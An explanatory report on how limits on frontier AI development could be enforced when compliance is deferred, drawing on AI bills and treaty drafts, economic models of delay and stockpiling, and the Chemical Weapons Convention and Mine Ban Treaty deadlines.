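# Enforcing limits on advanced AI development when compliance is postponed

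## What is deferred compliance, and which AI limits involve it?

Deferred compliance is an arrangement in which governments agree on a limit, or a legislature enacts one, but some or all of the duties bind only later. It is common in arms control and environmental law, and many proposals to limit advanced AI include some version of it. For example, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Each state would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find every sizeable cluster of AI chips on its territory, register the chips and move them to sites open to international inspectors. The draft describes itself as an illustration and many of its numbers as guesses.

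During those 120 days, a government that meant to comply would count and move its hardware, while one that did not could hide some of its chips or let a forbidden training run finish. The draft's ban on large training runs has no grace period, so it would apply from the first day, when inspectors would not yet have a list of where the chips were. The draft also forbids states to split up or conceal clusters to escape the count, but someone would still have to detect violations.

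The 120 days are only the last part of the wait, because treaties usually take effect some time after states sign them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty on nuclear warheads in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994. The interval is the whole period from the announcement of a limit to the date parties must obey it, and most of the problems with deferred compliance arise during this period.

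### Forms of deferral

The simplest form of deferred compliance is a later start date. New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most capable AI models, takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Until then, a developer in New York has no obligations under it.

A phased schedule spreads the duties over several dates. The voluntary accord between the White House and six technology companies sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for external auditors and another a month later for minimum internal standards, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

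Some limits exempt systems that already exist. The If Anyone Builds It draft does so partially. Its article on training does not require states to delete existing models, but it caps further training of them at one-tenth of the ceiling for new models. Such an exemption rewards whoever finishes a model before the rule takes effect.

An extension delays a compliance date that has already been set. The main AI example is the European Union's postponement of duties under its AI Act. An extension is conditional if the party receiving it has to do something in return, such as open a site to inspectors or hand over an inventory. The regulator gets nothing in return for an unconditional extension.

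In suspended enforcement, penalties are on hold while the parties keep negotiating or keep meeting their obligations. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted restrictions on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Under the deal's snapback rule, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This default matters because it means a deadlock in the council restores the penalties instead of leaving a violator unpunished.

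An ultimatum is a demand with a deadline and a threatened penalty for refusal. In the summer of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause AI development, and warned that the Senate would act if they did not, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. This was only partly an ultimatum, because it set no deadline beyond "now" and a single senator cannot make the Senate act. It also lacked an assurance, which is a promise not to penalize a party that complies. Sanders was already promoting a bill to outlaw building more AI computing capacity in the United States, so a company that paused had no reason to expect to be left alone.

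Deferral can also apply to leaving an agreement. A state that wanted to quit the draft treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, surrender its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. By the time it was released from the treaty, it would have little hardware left to quickly build the AI that the treaty restricts.

### Late duties, late penalties and late inspections

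A "delayed" law may postpone the duty, the penalty or the inspection, and the consequences differ. People often use the word without saying which they mean.

If a duty takes effect after a delay, the conduct it will restrict stays legal until then. A company that buys twice its usual number of chips the month before a ban breaks no rule. A regulator can respond to this stockpiling only by shortening the delay or writing the limit to cover what people already hold.

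If only the penalty is postponed, the conduct is unlawful but goes unpunished at first. Under the European Union's AI Act, makers of general-purpose AI models had duties from August 2025, but the European Commission could fine them only from August 2026. During that year, the threat of a fine gave companies no reason to comply, though they still had to consider their reputation and their later dealings with the regulator.

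Late inspection is easy to overlook because the rules are formally in force. In Illinois, annual independent audits of frontier developers begin only in 2028, as Tam notes. Until the first audit, outsiders depend largely on what a company chooses to tell them. A late auditor may still uncover an old violation if the records survive, but the first inventory is a harder problem. Inspectors check all later compliance against this baseline declaration, and anything a party hides before making it may never be recorded. The 120-day rule in the draft treaty has this weakness.

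### Compute, chips and the companies that hold them

Most proposed limits on AI restrict compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), elementary calculations such as multiplications. Pre-training builds the model from large bodies of data. Post-training then refines it and usually takes less compute.

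A training threshold is a limit set in floating-point operations (FLOP). The If Anyone Builds It draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training above 10^23. US bills have set a threshold a hundred times higher, with milder requirements. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, would require developers to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations for government testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Department of Energy would have to start the tests within 90 days of enactment.

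A few months' delay allows little computation on a rack of chips in an office, but a great deal at a frontier laboratory. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision the draft treaty uses. The draft would let anyone keep up to 16 of them (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside the monitored sites. At full speed, 16 chips would need two years to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 chips would reach it in under three hours, and would reach 10^26 in about 12 days. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of full speed, but even at that rate the data centre could perform about 4 × 10^26 operations in 120 days, some four hundred times the ceiling.

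Regulators can apply thresholds before training starts, without examining the model. But as methods improve, developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so a threshold set today may miss dangerous models by the time it takes effect. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The treaty would let the head of the new international agency change a threshold immediately in an urgent case, for thirty days, after which the agency's council would have to agree. The longer the delay before a limit takes effect, the more important it is to have a quick way to update it, like the one in the treaty.

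Few companies can train frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. In the United States, they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Lawmakers have tried to define this group by money as well as compute. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would require every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish information and report incidents. It would require annual audits only for developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, as the post *Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act* explains.

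Very few companies supply advanced AI chips. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, pointed out in Persuasion that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, that the Dutch company ASML is the only builder of the lithography machines needed to make them, and that Nvidia produces most of the leading designs. The data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. Miotti concludes that governments could monitor a prohibition on superintelligence, but he expects them to lose this ability within years as chips and algorithms become more efficient. His argument is stronger for large, known sites than for chips that somebody has already bought and moved.

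Cloud providers matter because developers can rent chips from them, often from another country, instead of buying their own. Chinese developers used this route to reach chips that US export controls kept them from buying, and the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against the practice on 16 November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A week later the department added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping restricted chips reach China, to its list of restricted foreign firms. A limit that applied only to chip owners would miss customers who rent, but the cloud provider knows who is paying and can cut off their access.

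### Limits in force and proposals in December 2026

No treaty limiting frontier AI is in force. Miotti and the drafters at If Anyone Builds It want a prohibition. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including some chief executives, asked only for the means of setting a limit, leaving the limit itself for later. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides.

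Opponents doubt that a treaty would hold. The Washington Free Beacon notes that there were five recognised nuclear states when the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified, and that four more countries have acquired the bomb since. It argues that American security guarantees restrained other countries far more than the treaty did. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the same history and notes that the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number lower than it might have been. A count of nuclear states cannot settle this, since nobody knows how many there would have been without the treaty. The point about guarantees is stronger, and it applies to any AI agreement that requires a state to give up something it thinks it needs for its defence.

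The US Congress has not enacted any of the bills on frontier AI. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious ones on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original version with Trahan, has not formally joined the new one.
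- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast a developer's models gain capability.

The SAFE AI Act is the clearest case of deferral among the three. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most duties would begin in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. The 18-month figure may change, because the sponsors were still asking for comments on the forthcoming text when they published their outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

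Whether 18 months is too long depends on how fast AI advances. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, argues that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do essentially all the work of developing their successors, might begin as soon as the summer of 2027, and that any limit on it must be in place within nine months at most. On that forecast, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect about a year too late. But a new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and imposing a duty before anyone can check compliance also causes problems.

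Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further with a bill to ban superintelligence outright. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects both a ban and a pause. On 30 November he outlined legislation that might include a 60- to 90-day wait before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. This reverses the usual order of deferred compliance, because the rule would apply immediately and delay the technology. In September, President Trump dismissed earlier calls for a slowdown, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A presidential veto remains an obstacle even though Democrats will control both houses from January.

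The states have enacted more, mostly disclosure rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, but it does not cap what they may build. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that go much further, including emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations are not law either, and the legislature does not return until 7 December.

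There is little direct evidence about how AI developers behave while a limit is pending, because no binding international limit on frontier AI has gone through an interval between agreement and compliance, and the state laws already in effect require only paperwork. Most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Arms-control treaties show how rival states treat deadlines on weapons they value, though missiles are easier to count than training runs. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, has a long record of phased deadlines, but industry could find substitutes for most of those chemicals. Chip export controls cover the same hardware as an AI limit would, but one government imposes them on buyers who never agreed to them. Postponed AI laws and company pledges involve the companies an AI limit would cover, but their duties are much lighter. Formal models can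 identify the conditions under which a delay becomes dangerous, but not whether those conditions hold.

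## Why do actors delay, prepare or rush before a deadline?

A developer that learns of a limit 18 months before it takes effect can start preparing, wait to see whether the deadline is postponed, or rush to finish whatever the limit will forbid. It can also combine these, for example by delaying audit work while speeding up a training run. Economists have studied the same choices mostly in pollution control, where there are enough firms and deadlines to measure how firms respond.

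### Waiting for an extension

Preparation costs money now, and an extension may make it unnecessary. Suppose a company must spend K = $20 million to get ready for a deadline, the penalty for being unprepared is P = $100 million, and the regulator catches an unprepared company with probability d = 0.5. If the date were certain to hold, waiting would cost 0.5 × $100 million = $50 million on average, so the company would prepare. If there is instead a probability q of an extension, which would spare the company the penalty, the expected cost of waiting falls to (1 − q)dP. Preparing then saves money only if K is below that figure.

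At q = 0.2, waiting costs 40 on average and preparing costs 20, so the company prepares. At q = 0.7, waiting costs only 15, so it waits. The company switches at q = 0.6, where both cost 20, and in general at q = 1 − K/(dP). Doubling the penalty raises the switching point to 0.8, and halving the chance of detection lowers it to 0.2. If the regulator catches fewer than one violator in five, the company waits even when it is sure there will be no extension.

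The example assumes that a company never has to spend the 20 if it gets an extension. If it had to spend the same sum a year later, q would no longer affect the decision (apart from the interest saved), and the company would prepare whenever K was below dP. The chance of an extension therefore encourages waiting only if the company expects to gain something from the extra time, such as a weaker rule, a further extension or a cheaper way to comply.

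Glazer and Lave (1995), in *Regulation by Prices and by Command*, show that firms may delay compliance when they hope it will become cheaper. In their example, a $1,000 device removes 1,000 units of pollution. Even under a tax of $1 per unit, which seems high enough to make a firm buy the device, the firm may pay the tax for now because the device might cost less next year. They conclude that a government that wants immediate investment may do better to order it than to tax the pollution. AI developers have a similar reason to wait, since tools for monitoring chips and testing models are likely to improve.

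Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, measured how uncertainty about a pending court ruling affected investment at American coal plants. In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced a rule to cut sulphur dioxide in 28 eastern states. From January 2010, plants in those states would have to surrender two emission permits instead of one for each ton they emitted. Florida, Minnesota and Texas argued in court that the rule should not cover them, so until the court ruled in December 2008, their plants had a better chance of escaping it than plants elsewhere. Plants in these three states installed fewer scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gas and are an expensive, irreversible investment. They relied more on permits and low-sulphur coal, which they could stop buying at any time.

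Between 2004 and 2009, average emissions per unit of fuel fell about four times as much in the other states under the rule as in Minnesota, Florida and Texas. Part of that gap arose because plants in the three states were cleaner to begin with, but Dorsey still found a difference when he compared only companies that ran plants in both groups of states. After the court released Minnesota from the rule and kept Florida and Texas in it, plants in Florida and Texas became more likely to install scrubbers. Dorsey estimates that the uncertainty raised compliance costs by $252 million.

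The coal plants prepared in ways they could undo. An AI developer in their position would probably draft a compliance plan and hire a few people, but put off rebuilding its data centres for inspectors. A regulator that asked only whether the company had started preparing would get a misleading answer.

The coal plants could not influence the court, but companies that wait for a regulator to extend a deadline can bring about the extension they hope for. Suppose the regulator will probably keep the deadline if most companies are ready (q = 0.2) and will probably extend it if most are not (q = 0.7), since it can hardly shut down a whole industry. If companies expect each other to prepare, they will prepare, and the deadline will probably hold. If they expect each other to wait, they will wait, and the regulator will probably extend it. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, even with the same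 costs, penalties and inspectors. The outcome depends on what companies believe about each other and about the regulator, so an earlier extension, like the European Union's postponement of duties under its AI Act, can make another more likely.

When a rule covers thousands of firms, no single firm changes q by failing to prepare. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so one or two large ones might be enough to change it. Gersbach and Glazer, in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, analyse firms that deliberately refuse to invest so that the government has to drop the rule. They find that an emissions tax may not overcome the problem but that tradeable permits can, even if nobody trades them. One plausible reason is that a firm that invests while others refuse has permits to sell to them. Tradeable permits would suit a cap on total compute better than an outright ban on a kind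 of training, which gives companies nothing to trade.

Extensions do not always ruin a limit. The US Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required carmakers to cut emissions by 90 per cent by 1975, which nobody could do with the technology of 1970. The law allowed the head of the EPA to suspend the standards for a year if carmakers could not meet them. According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, the agency held hearings and made its own technical assessments between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to do so. The standards were delayed by several years, but Glazer and Lave note that they still forced manufacturers to adopt catalytic converters. Because the EPA made its own assessments, it did not have to take the carmakers' word for what was possible. An AI regulator would need similar expertise of its own before it could safely offer extensions to companies that say they cannot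 comply.

### Why an authority extends a deadline it meant to keep

A regulator can sincerely intend to enforce a deadline and still prefer to postpone it when it arrives. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the standard account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977).

Suppose a limit is worth 60 to the authority if companies are ready for it. If they are not ready, enforcing it would shut down useful services and leave the authority with −10, while extending the deadline would leave it with 0. Before the deadline, the authority's best plan is to promise never to extend, because companies that believe the promise will prepare. But once companies have missed the deadline, the authority extends it because 0 is better than −10. Companies can predict this, so they wait, and the authority ends up with 0 instead of 60, even though it never changed its goals or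 misjudged the facts.

Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where a government does not want anyone to build. If people were sure it would never build dams there, nobody would live there. But people know that the government will protect the houses once there are enough of them, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. Building has to be illegal from the start, because a promise not to protect the houses will not stop people from building them.

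Their general argument uses two periods. Let x₁ be what companies do before the deadline, π₂ the authority's decision when it arrives, and S the value of the outcome to society. The authority chooses π₂ after x₁ has happened, so it picks whatever is best given x₁. A plan made beforehand would also account for the effect of π₂ on x₁, since companies act on the policy they expect. This adds a term to the calculation, equal to the change in x₁ that π₂ causes multiplied by the effect of x₁ on S. The two choices agree only if that term is zero, which means that either companies ignore the expected policy or their preparation does not affect S. For the argument to hold, companies need only some idea of how the authority will react to a missed deadline.

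The remedy in the article's title is a rule that the authority cannot easily abandon. The snapback provision in the Iran deal, which restored sanctions by default, was such a rule. An AI law could likewise say that the limit takes effect on the set date unless the legislature votes for a delay. A determined majority could still delay the limit, but a divided legislature would leave the deadline in place.

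Another approach is to set deadlines well before the final date for steps that are hard to undo. Glazer and Lave consider a government that expects to lose office and fears its successor will scrap its policy. Such a government has reason to order irreversible investments while it still can. For AI, moving chips to monitored sites is a better early milestone than publishing a plan, since a later government would have to pay to reverse the move.

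Holding rigidly to a deadline may do more harm than extending it if nobody has worked out how to inspect a data centre without exposing trade secrets by the time inspections are due. The problem does not always arise. If an authority believed an unprepared developer was months from building superintelligence, it would consider an extension worse than any disruption, and companies would know it. The risk is greatest for limits whose benefits seem distant on the day they take effect, while the burdens of enforcing them are immediate.

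### Rushing to beat the limit

An announced restriction can also speed up the activity it restricts. In 2008 the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this the "green paradox" in an argument about climate policy. Suppose the owner of an oil field can sell a barrel today for a profit of $50, or in ten years for a profit worth $55 in today's money. The owner leaves the oil in the ground. If the government then announces a carbon tax that will reduce the later profit to $40, the owner sells now. When many owners do the same, the price falls and people burn more oil in the years before the tax takes effect. The danger comes from policies that start mild and are scheduled to tighten. It is smaller where owners cannot pump faster, or where the tax makes some of the oil not worth extracting.

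Unlike oil left in the ground, unused computing time cannot be saved for later. Developers therefore already have a strong reason to keep their hardware busy, and may have little spare capacity to use when a limit is announced. They can still move chips from other work to the training run that the limit will forbid. But while oil can be burned only once, a model finished before the deadline remains useful for years unless the limit also covers its use. A rush to train could therefore do more lasting damage than a rush to pump oil.

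The best measurements of a rush before a deadline come from American truck sales. In 2001 the EPA set much stricter pollution standards for new diesel engines, starting with the 2007 model year. Trucks already on the road were exempt. In *Anticipation and environmental regulation*, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018) found that buyers bought 31,164 extra trucks ahead of the new standard, and that sales then fell by about the same amount. They estimated that the early purchases caused up to $118 million in environmental damage over the trucks' lifetimes.

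*Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, the working-paper version (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017), explains why firms buy early. The EPA expected the standard to add $3,230 to the price of a truck at first and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs, while industry analysts expected surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. A haulage firm buys a truck when the profits it expects from the truck at least cover the price. A truck bought just before prices rise will compete against costlier ones, so firms keep buying until the extra purchases eliminate that advantage. To isolate this effect, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins modelled monthly sales from 1991 to 2015 using oil prices, economic output and seasonal patterns, then examined the sales around the deadline that the model did not explain. They also note a partial benefit, which is that the new trucks pushed some of the oldest and dirtiest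 ones off the road.

A similar pattern appeared before the EPA's previous diesel standard took effect. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that production of heavy trucks in the United States and Canada rose by 20 to 23 per cent in the six months before that deadline. They thought early buying was a possible cause but could not rule out others. A study by the consultancy ERM (2022) found no effect on jobs in truck manufacturing around four such deadlines, including those in 2004 and 2007. This is consistent with the sales figures, because a factory can meet a few months of extra orders with overtime.

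The truck buyers had more than five years' notice, but sales jumped only in the final months. A truck bought earlier would have spent more of its life competing on equal terms before the rule took effect, so its owner would have gained less from the rule. Chips become obsolete faster than trucks, so buyers stockpiling them also have reason to wait until shortly before a deadline, if suppliers can deliver in time.

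A firm date makes the rush worse. Companies won't pay to beat a deadline they expect to move, so the credibility that gets them to prepare also gets them to buy early. An authority that convinces everyone it will not extend the deadline should expect more stockpiling, and needs to design the limit to discourage it. The truck standard rewarded early buyers because it covered only new vehicles. A cap on how much computation a developer may use, whenever it bought the chips, would remove most of the reward for hoarding them, though it would do nothing about models the developer had already trained.

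### Unable or unwilling

In all these examples, parties miss deadlines because they benefit from doing so. Abram and Antonia Chayes thought this was usually the wrong explanation for states. In *On Compliance* (1993), they start from the assumption that states generally intend to keep their treaties. A state does not have to sign an agreement that goes against its interests, and it often spends years shaping the text. Afterwards, its officials mostly follow the rule out of routine, because weighing the advantages and disadvantages again each time would take effort they need elsewhere.

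When states fail to comply with a treaty, Chayes and Chayes blame vague wording, lack of capacity, and the time that large social and economic changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Capacity matters particularly when a treaty binds states but restricts what private companies do, as an AI treaty would. A government then has to pass laws, write regulations and hire inspectors before it can do what it promised.

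Chayes and Chayes recommend help with money and expertise, better ways to settle disputes over wording, and openness about what each party is doing. If a state must keep explaining itself, it eventually runs out of excuses and has to either comply or defy the treaty openly, which even powerful states find uncomfortable. They would reserve coercion for egregious cases. They also think a treaty can survive a good deal of non-compliance, much as American police tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit. That comparison does not suit a ban on superintelligence, because one violation might defeat the ban's purpose. Chayes and Chayes themselves expected less tolerance where national security was at stake.

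Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but think it shows very little. They compare treaties to the concerts of a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states mostly sign treaties that require roughly what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The Montreal Protocol was shallow at first, since most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification.

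One paper's model of tariff agreements shows why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other abandons the deal for a time. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. With the numbers chosen for the model, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The paper's explanation for weak penalties is that political leaders know they may want to break the rules themselves one day, so they set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to leave themselves room. A government that wanted to keep the option of exceeding an AI limit would have the same motive.

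Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954, treaties restricted how much oily water a ship could discharge at sea, and ships widely ignored them. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead, and nearly all owners complied although the tanks were expensive. Chayes and Chayes argue that owners complied because inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Monitoring and penalties improved at the same time, so it is unclear from this case which mattered more.

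In the deadline example, Chayes and Chayes would lower K through assistance and raise d through openness, while Downs and colleagues insist that P must also be large. If P is zero, catching every violator changes nothing. Chayes and Chayes could reply that exposure is itself a penalty. They cite Japan, which accepted a ban on ivory imports in 1989 to avoid isolation, but they also report that the United States had hinted at trade sanctions.

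Applied to a postponed AI limit, the management view of Chayes and Chayes predicts that most parties that miss the deadline will be governments with few technical staff, or developers unsure which training runs count. On this view, clearer rules, technical help and more time should get most of them to comply. The enforcement view of Downs and colleagues predicts that the main violators will be the leading laboratories and the states behind them, which can easily comply but gain the most from continuing. On this view, more time will not help unless the penalty also grows. Downs and colleagues would also expect almost everyone to meet a requirement to publish a safety policy, but far fewer to respect a cap on training.

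High compliance with an easy duty therefore cannot settle the dispute. A better test would be a clear, demanding duty that inspectors could check, imposed on a well-funded developer. If the developer missed the deadline, it could not convincingly blame confusion or incapacity. If it complied without the threat of a serious penalty, that would count against Downs and colleagues' argument.

Investigators could also learn from duties that begin before their penalties, as the European Union's did for makers of general-purpose models. If companies were short of capacity, their compliance should improve gradually as they hire staff and build systems. If they were waiting for the threat of a fine, it should jump shortly before the fines begin. Some companies might show a late jump because they needed that long to comply, so investigators would want to know when each one started work.

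## Do parties meet arms-control deadlines that run for years?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best-measured case of a long deadline in disarmament. When it entered into force on 29 April 1997, its members had to stop making, acquiring and using chemical weapons at once, but they had ten years to destroy their existing stockpiles. Inspectors watched the destruction and recorded each state's progress. Every state with declared weapons eventually destroyed them. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, five and eleven years after 2012, the latest date the treaty allowed even with an extension. Neither faced a penalty.

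### The chemical weapons timetable

The Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest schedule covered Category 1, the weapons based on the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, VX and mustard. A state had to destroy 1 per cent of them by April 2000, 20 per cent by April 2002, 45 per cent by April 2004 and the rest by April 2007. It had to destroy weapons based on other chemicals, as well as empty munitions, by April 2002, five years after the treaty took effect.

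A state that could not finish destroying its Category 1 chemical weapons in time had until April 2006 to ask for an extension. It submitted the request to the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, and the conference of all members then decided. An extension had to be as short as possible and could not run past 29 April 2012, fifteen years after the treaty entered into force.

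Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of the roughly 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents that members declared. The table takes its figures and deadlines from Asada's *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), with later completion dates added.

| State | Declared stock (tons) | Final deadline | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
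| Albania | 16 | April 2007 | July 2007 |
| South Korea | about 2,000 (estimate) | December 2008 | July 2008 |
| India | about 2,000 (estimate) | April 2009 | March 2009 |
| Libya | about 1,400 | April 2012 | January 2014 (Category 1) |
| Russia | about 40,000 | April 2012 | September 2017 |
| United States | about 28,000 | April 2012 | July 2023 |

South Korea and India are the only two parties that received an extension and met the new deadline. Both had modest stocks and had asked for two years or less. Albania missed its date by about ten weeks, reportedly because its incinerator burned out. It told the council about the delay two days before the deadline but never requested an extension, so it was technically in violation.

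The early milestones were a good indicator of Russia's later delays. Russia did not destroy the first 1 per cent of its chemical weapons until 2003, three years after the original date. In April 2008, a year after the ten-year deadline, members had destroyed only 37 per cent of the world's declared agents, according to The Daily Star's *New deadline set to rid world of chemical weapons*. By November 2011 they had destroyed 71 per cent of Category 1 weapons. The OPCW's director-general called this unparalleled in disarmament, but reported that the two largest holders would miss the final deadline.

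### Why Russia and the United States were late

Russia inherited the world's largest chemical arsenal from the Soviet Union but had little money to destroy it, so it depended on foreign help to build the destruction plants. Some of that help came from the American Nunn–Lugar programme, which paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. In 2002 G8 leaders promised up to $20 billion over ten years for a wider effort that included chemical weapons. By then Russia had missed two of its milestones.

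The United States had money and an early start. In 1985 Congress ordered the army to destroy the existing stock of chemical weapons by 1994, at an expected cost of about $2 billion. The work eventually cost around $40 billion. The army burned most of the weapons in incinerators, but people living near the depots in Kentucky and Colorado feared the smoke. In 1996 Congress barred the army from building incinerators at those two sites until it had studied other methods. The army chose to neutralise the agents chemically, so it had to design and test new kinds of plant. The Kentucky plant did not start operating until 2019.

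When the United States asked for the full five-year extension in 2006, it told the other members that even this would probably not be enough. The extension therefore did little to speed up the work, but it kept the country within the rules for five more years.

The annual figures also show that steady progress can be a poor guide to when a party will finish. The United States had destroyed 83 per cent of its chemical weapons by the end of 2010 and 90 per cent a year later. At that pace it would have finished in the middle of 2013, but the last tenth took until July 2023 because it was at the two sites that had no working plant. Russia went from 49 to 60 per cent over the same year. At that pace it would have finished in 2015, but it took nearly two years longer. To estimate when a party will finish, an inspector has to know what remains and whether the means of dealing with it exist. The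 same would apply to an AI developer that had moved nine-tenths of its chips to monitored sites and kept the ones it found hardest to give up.

### After the final deadline

The Chemical Weapons Convention did not allow members to extend their destruction deadlines beyond April 2012, and by 2011 it was clear that Russia, the United States and Libya would miss that date. Libya's destruction plant had broken down in February 2011, just before the country's civil war, and United Nations sanctions kept it from importing parts. Members could have amended the treaty, declared the three states in violation, or found a way to let them continue destroying their weapons after the deadline.

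They chose to let them carry on, under supervision. The conference's decision, the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), left the deadline where it was and set out what a state had to do once it had missed it:

- It had to finish in the shortest time possible, at its own expense and with inspectors present.
- It had to submit a detailed plan with a completion date, listing the types and quantities of weapons that each plant would destroy each year.
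- It had to report on its progress at every regular session of the executive council and again at the annual conference, and explain what it was doing about any problems.
- It had to invite the council's chair, the director-general and a delegation to visit its plants and meet officials and, if possible, members of parliament.

The director-general also reported separately, using the inspectors' own findings, so members did not have to rely on the late party's account. The United States gave September 2023 as its completion date and finished two months early. Russia first gave December 2015, later moved the date to 2020, and finished in September 2017. It is unclear whether the rules made either country work faster, since both had large destruction programmes under way before the decision.

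The conference can suspend a member's rights if the member fails to fix a problem in time after the executive council has told it to, and it can bring especially grave cases to the United Nations. But the council never made the necessary request, and Asada notes that it did not regard such sanctions as workable. The conference relied on its general powers instead. It did not call the three states non-compliant in its decision, and it noted that they were late for reasons "unrelated to the commitment" they had made to destroy their weapons.

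Iran objected and wanted the conference to recognise the violation, report it to the United Nations and set a very short time limit for the remaining work. The objection had some force, because "the shortest time possible" set no fixed date and the late states chose their own completion dates. But a referral would have gone to the Security Council, where both Russia and the United States had a veto. Suspending the two countries' rights might also have put at risk the inspections that let other states follow the work. Most governments attributed the delays to technical and economic problems rather than political unwillingness, according to a briefing by CBW Events, a project that tracks chemical and biological weapons.

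The two governments had helped to create that impression. In 2011 the U.S. *Address to the Sixteenth Conference of the States Parties* acknowledged that the country would probably miss the deadline. The United States also offered members a briefing by the Pentagon official in charge of the programme, as it had the year before. Others have less reason to suspect a party that announces its lateness in advance and opens its plants.

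### Clearing mines, one extension at a time

Chemical weapons were stored in a few dozen known depots in a handful of countries. The Mine Ban Treaty, which entered into force in 1999, covers far more states and more complicated work. It forbids its members to use, make or keep antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten years to clear mined land. A state can ask for up to ten more years to clear land, and can ask again when those run out, but it cannot get an extension for stockpiles.

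The deadline for destroying stockpiles has the better record. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports that 94 states have finished, together destroying more than 55 million mines. Two other states are in violation. Greece, whose deadline was March 2008, still had about 261,000 mines, and Ukraine, whose deadline was June 2010, had nearly 3.4 million.

Mine clearance has gone more slowly than stockpile destruction. Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* (2025) counts 31 states that have finished clearing their land. Only five of them have finished since 2014, according to MAG's *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025). Another 32 still had clearance deadlines ahead of them, Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports. This comparison doesn't prove that the rule against extending stockpile deadlines sped up destruction, because the tasks are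 too different: an army knows where its stockpiles are, but a field may hold mines that nobody recorded.

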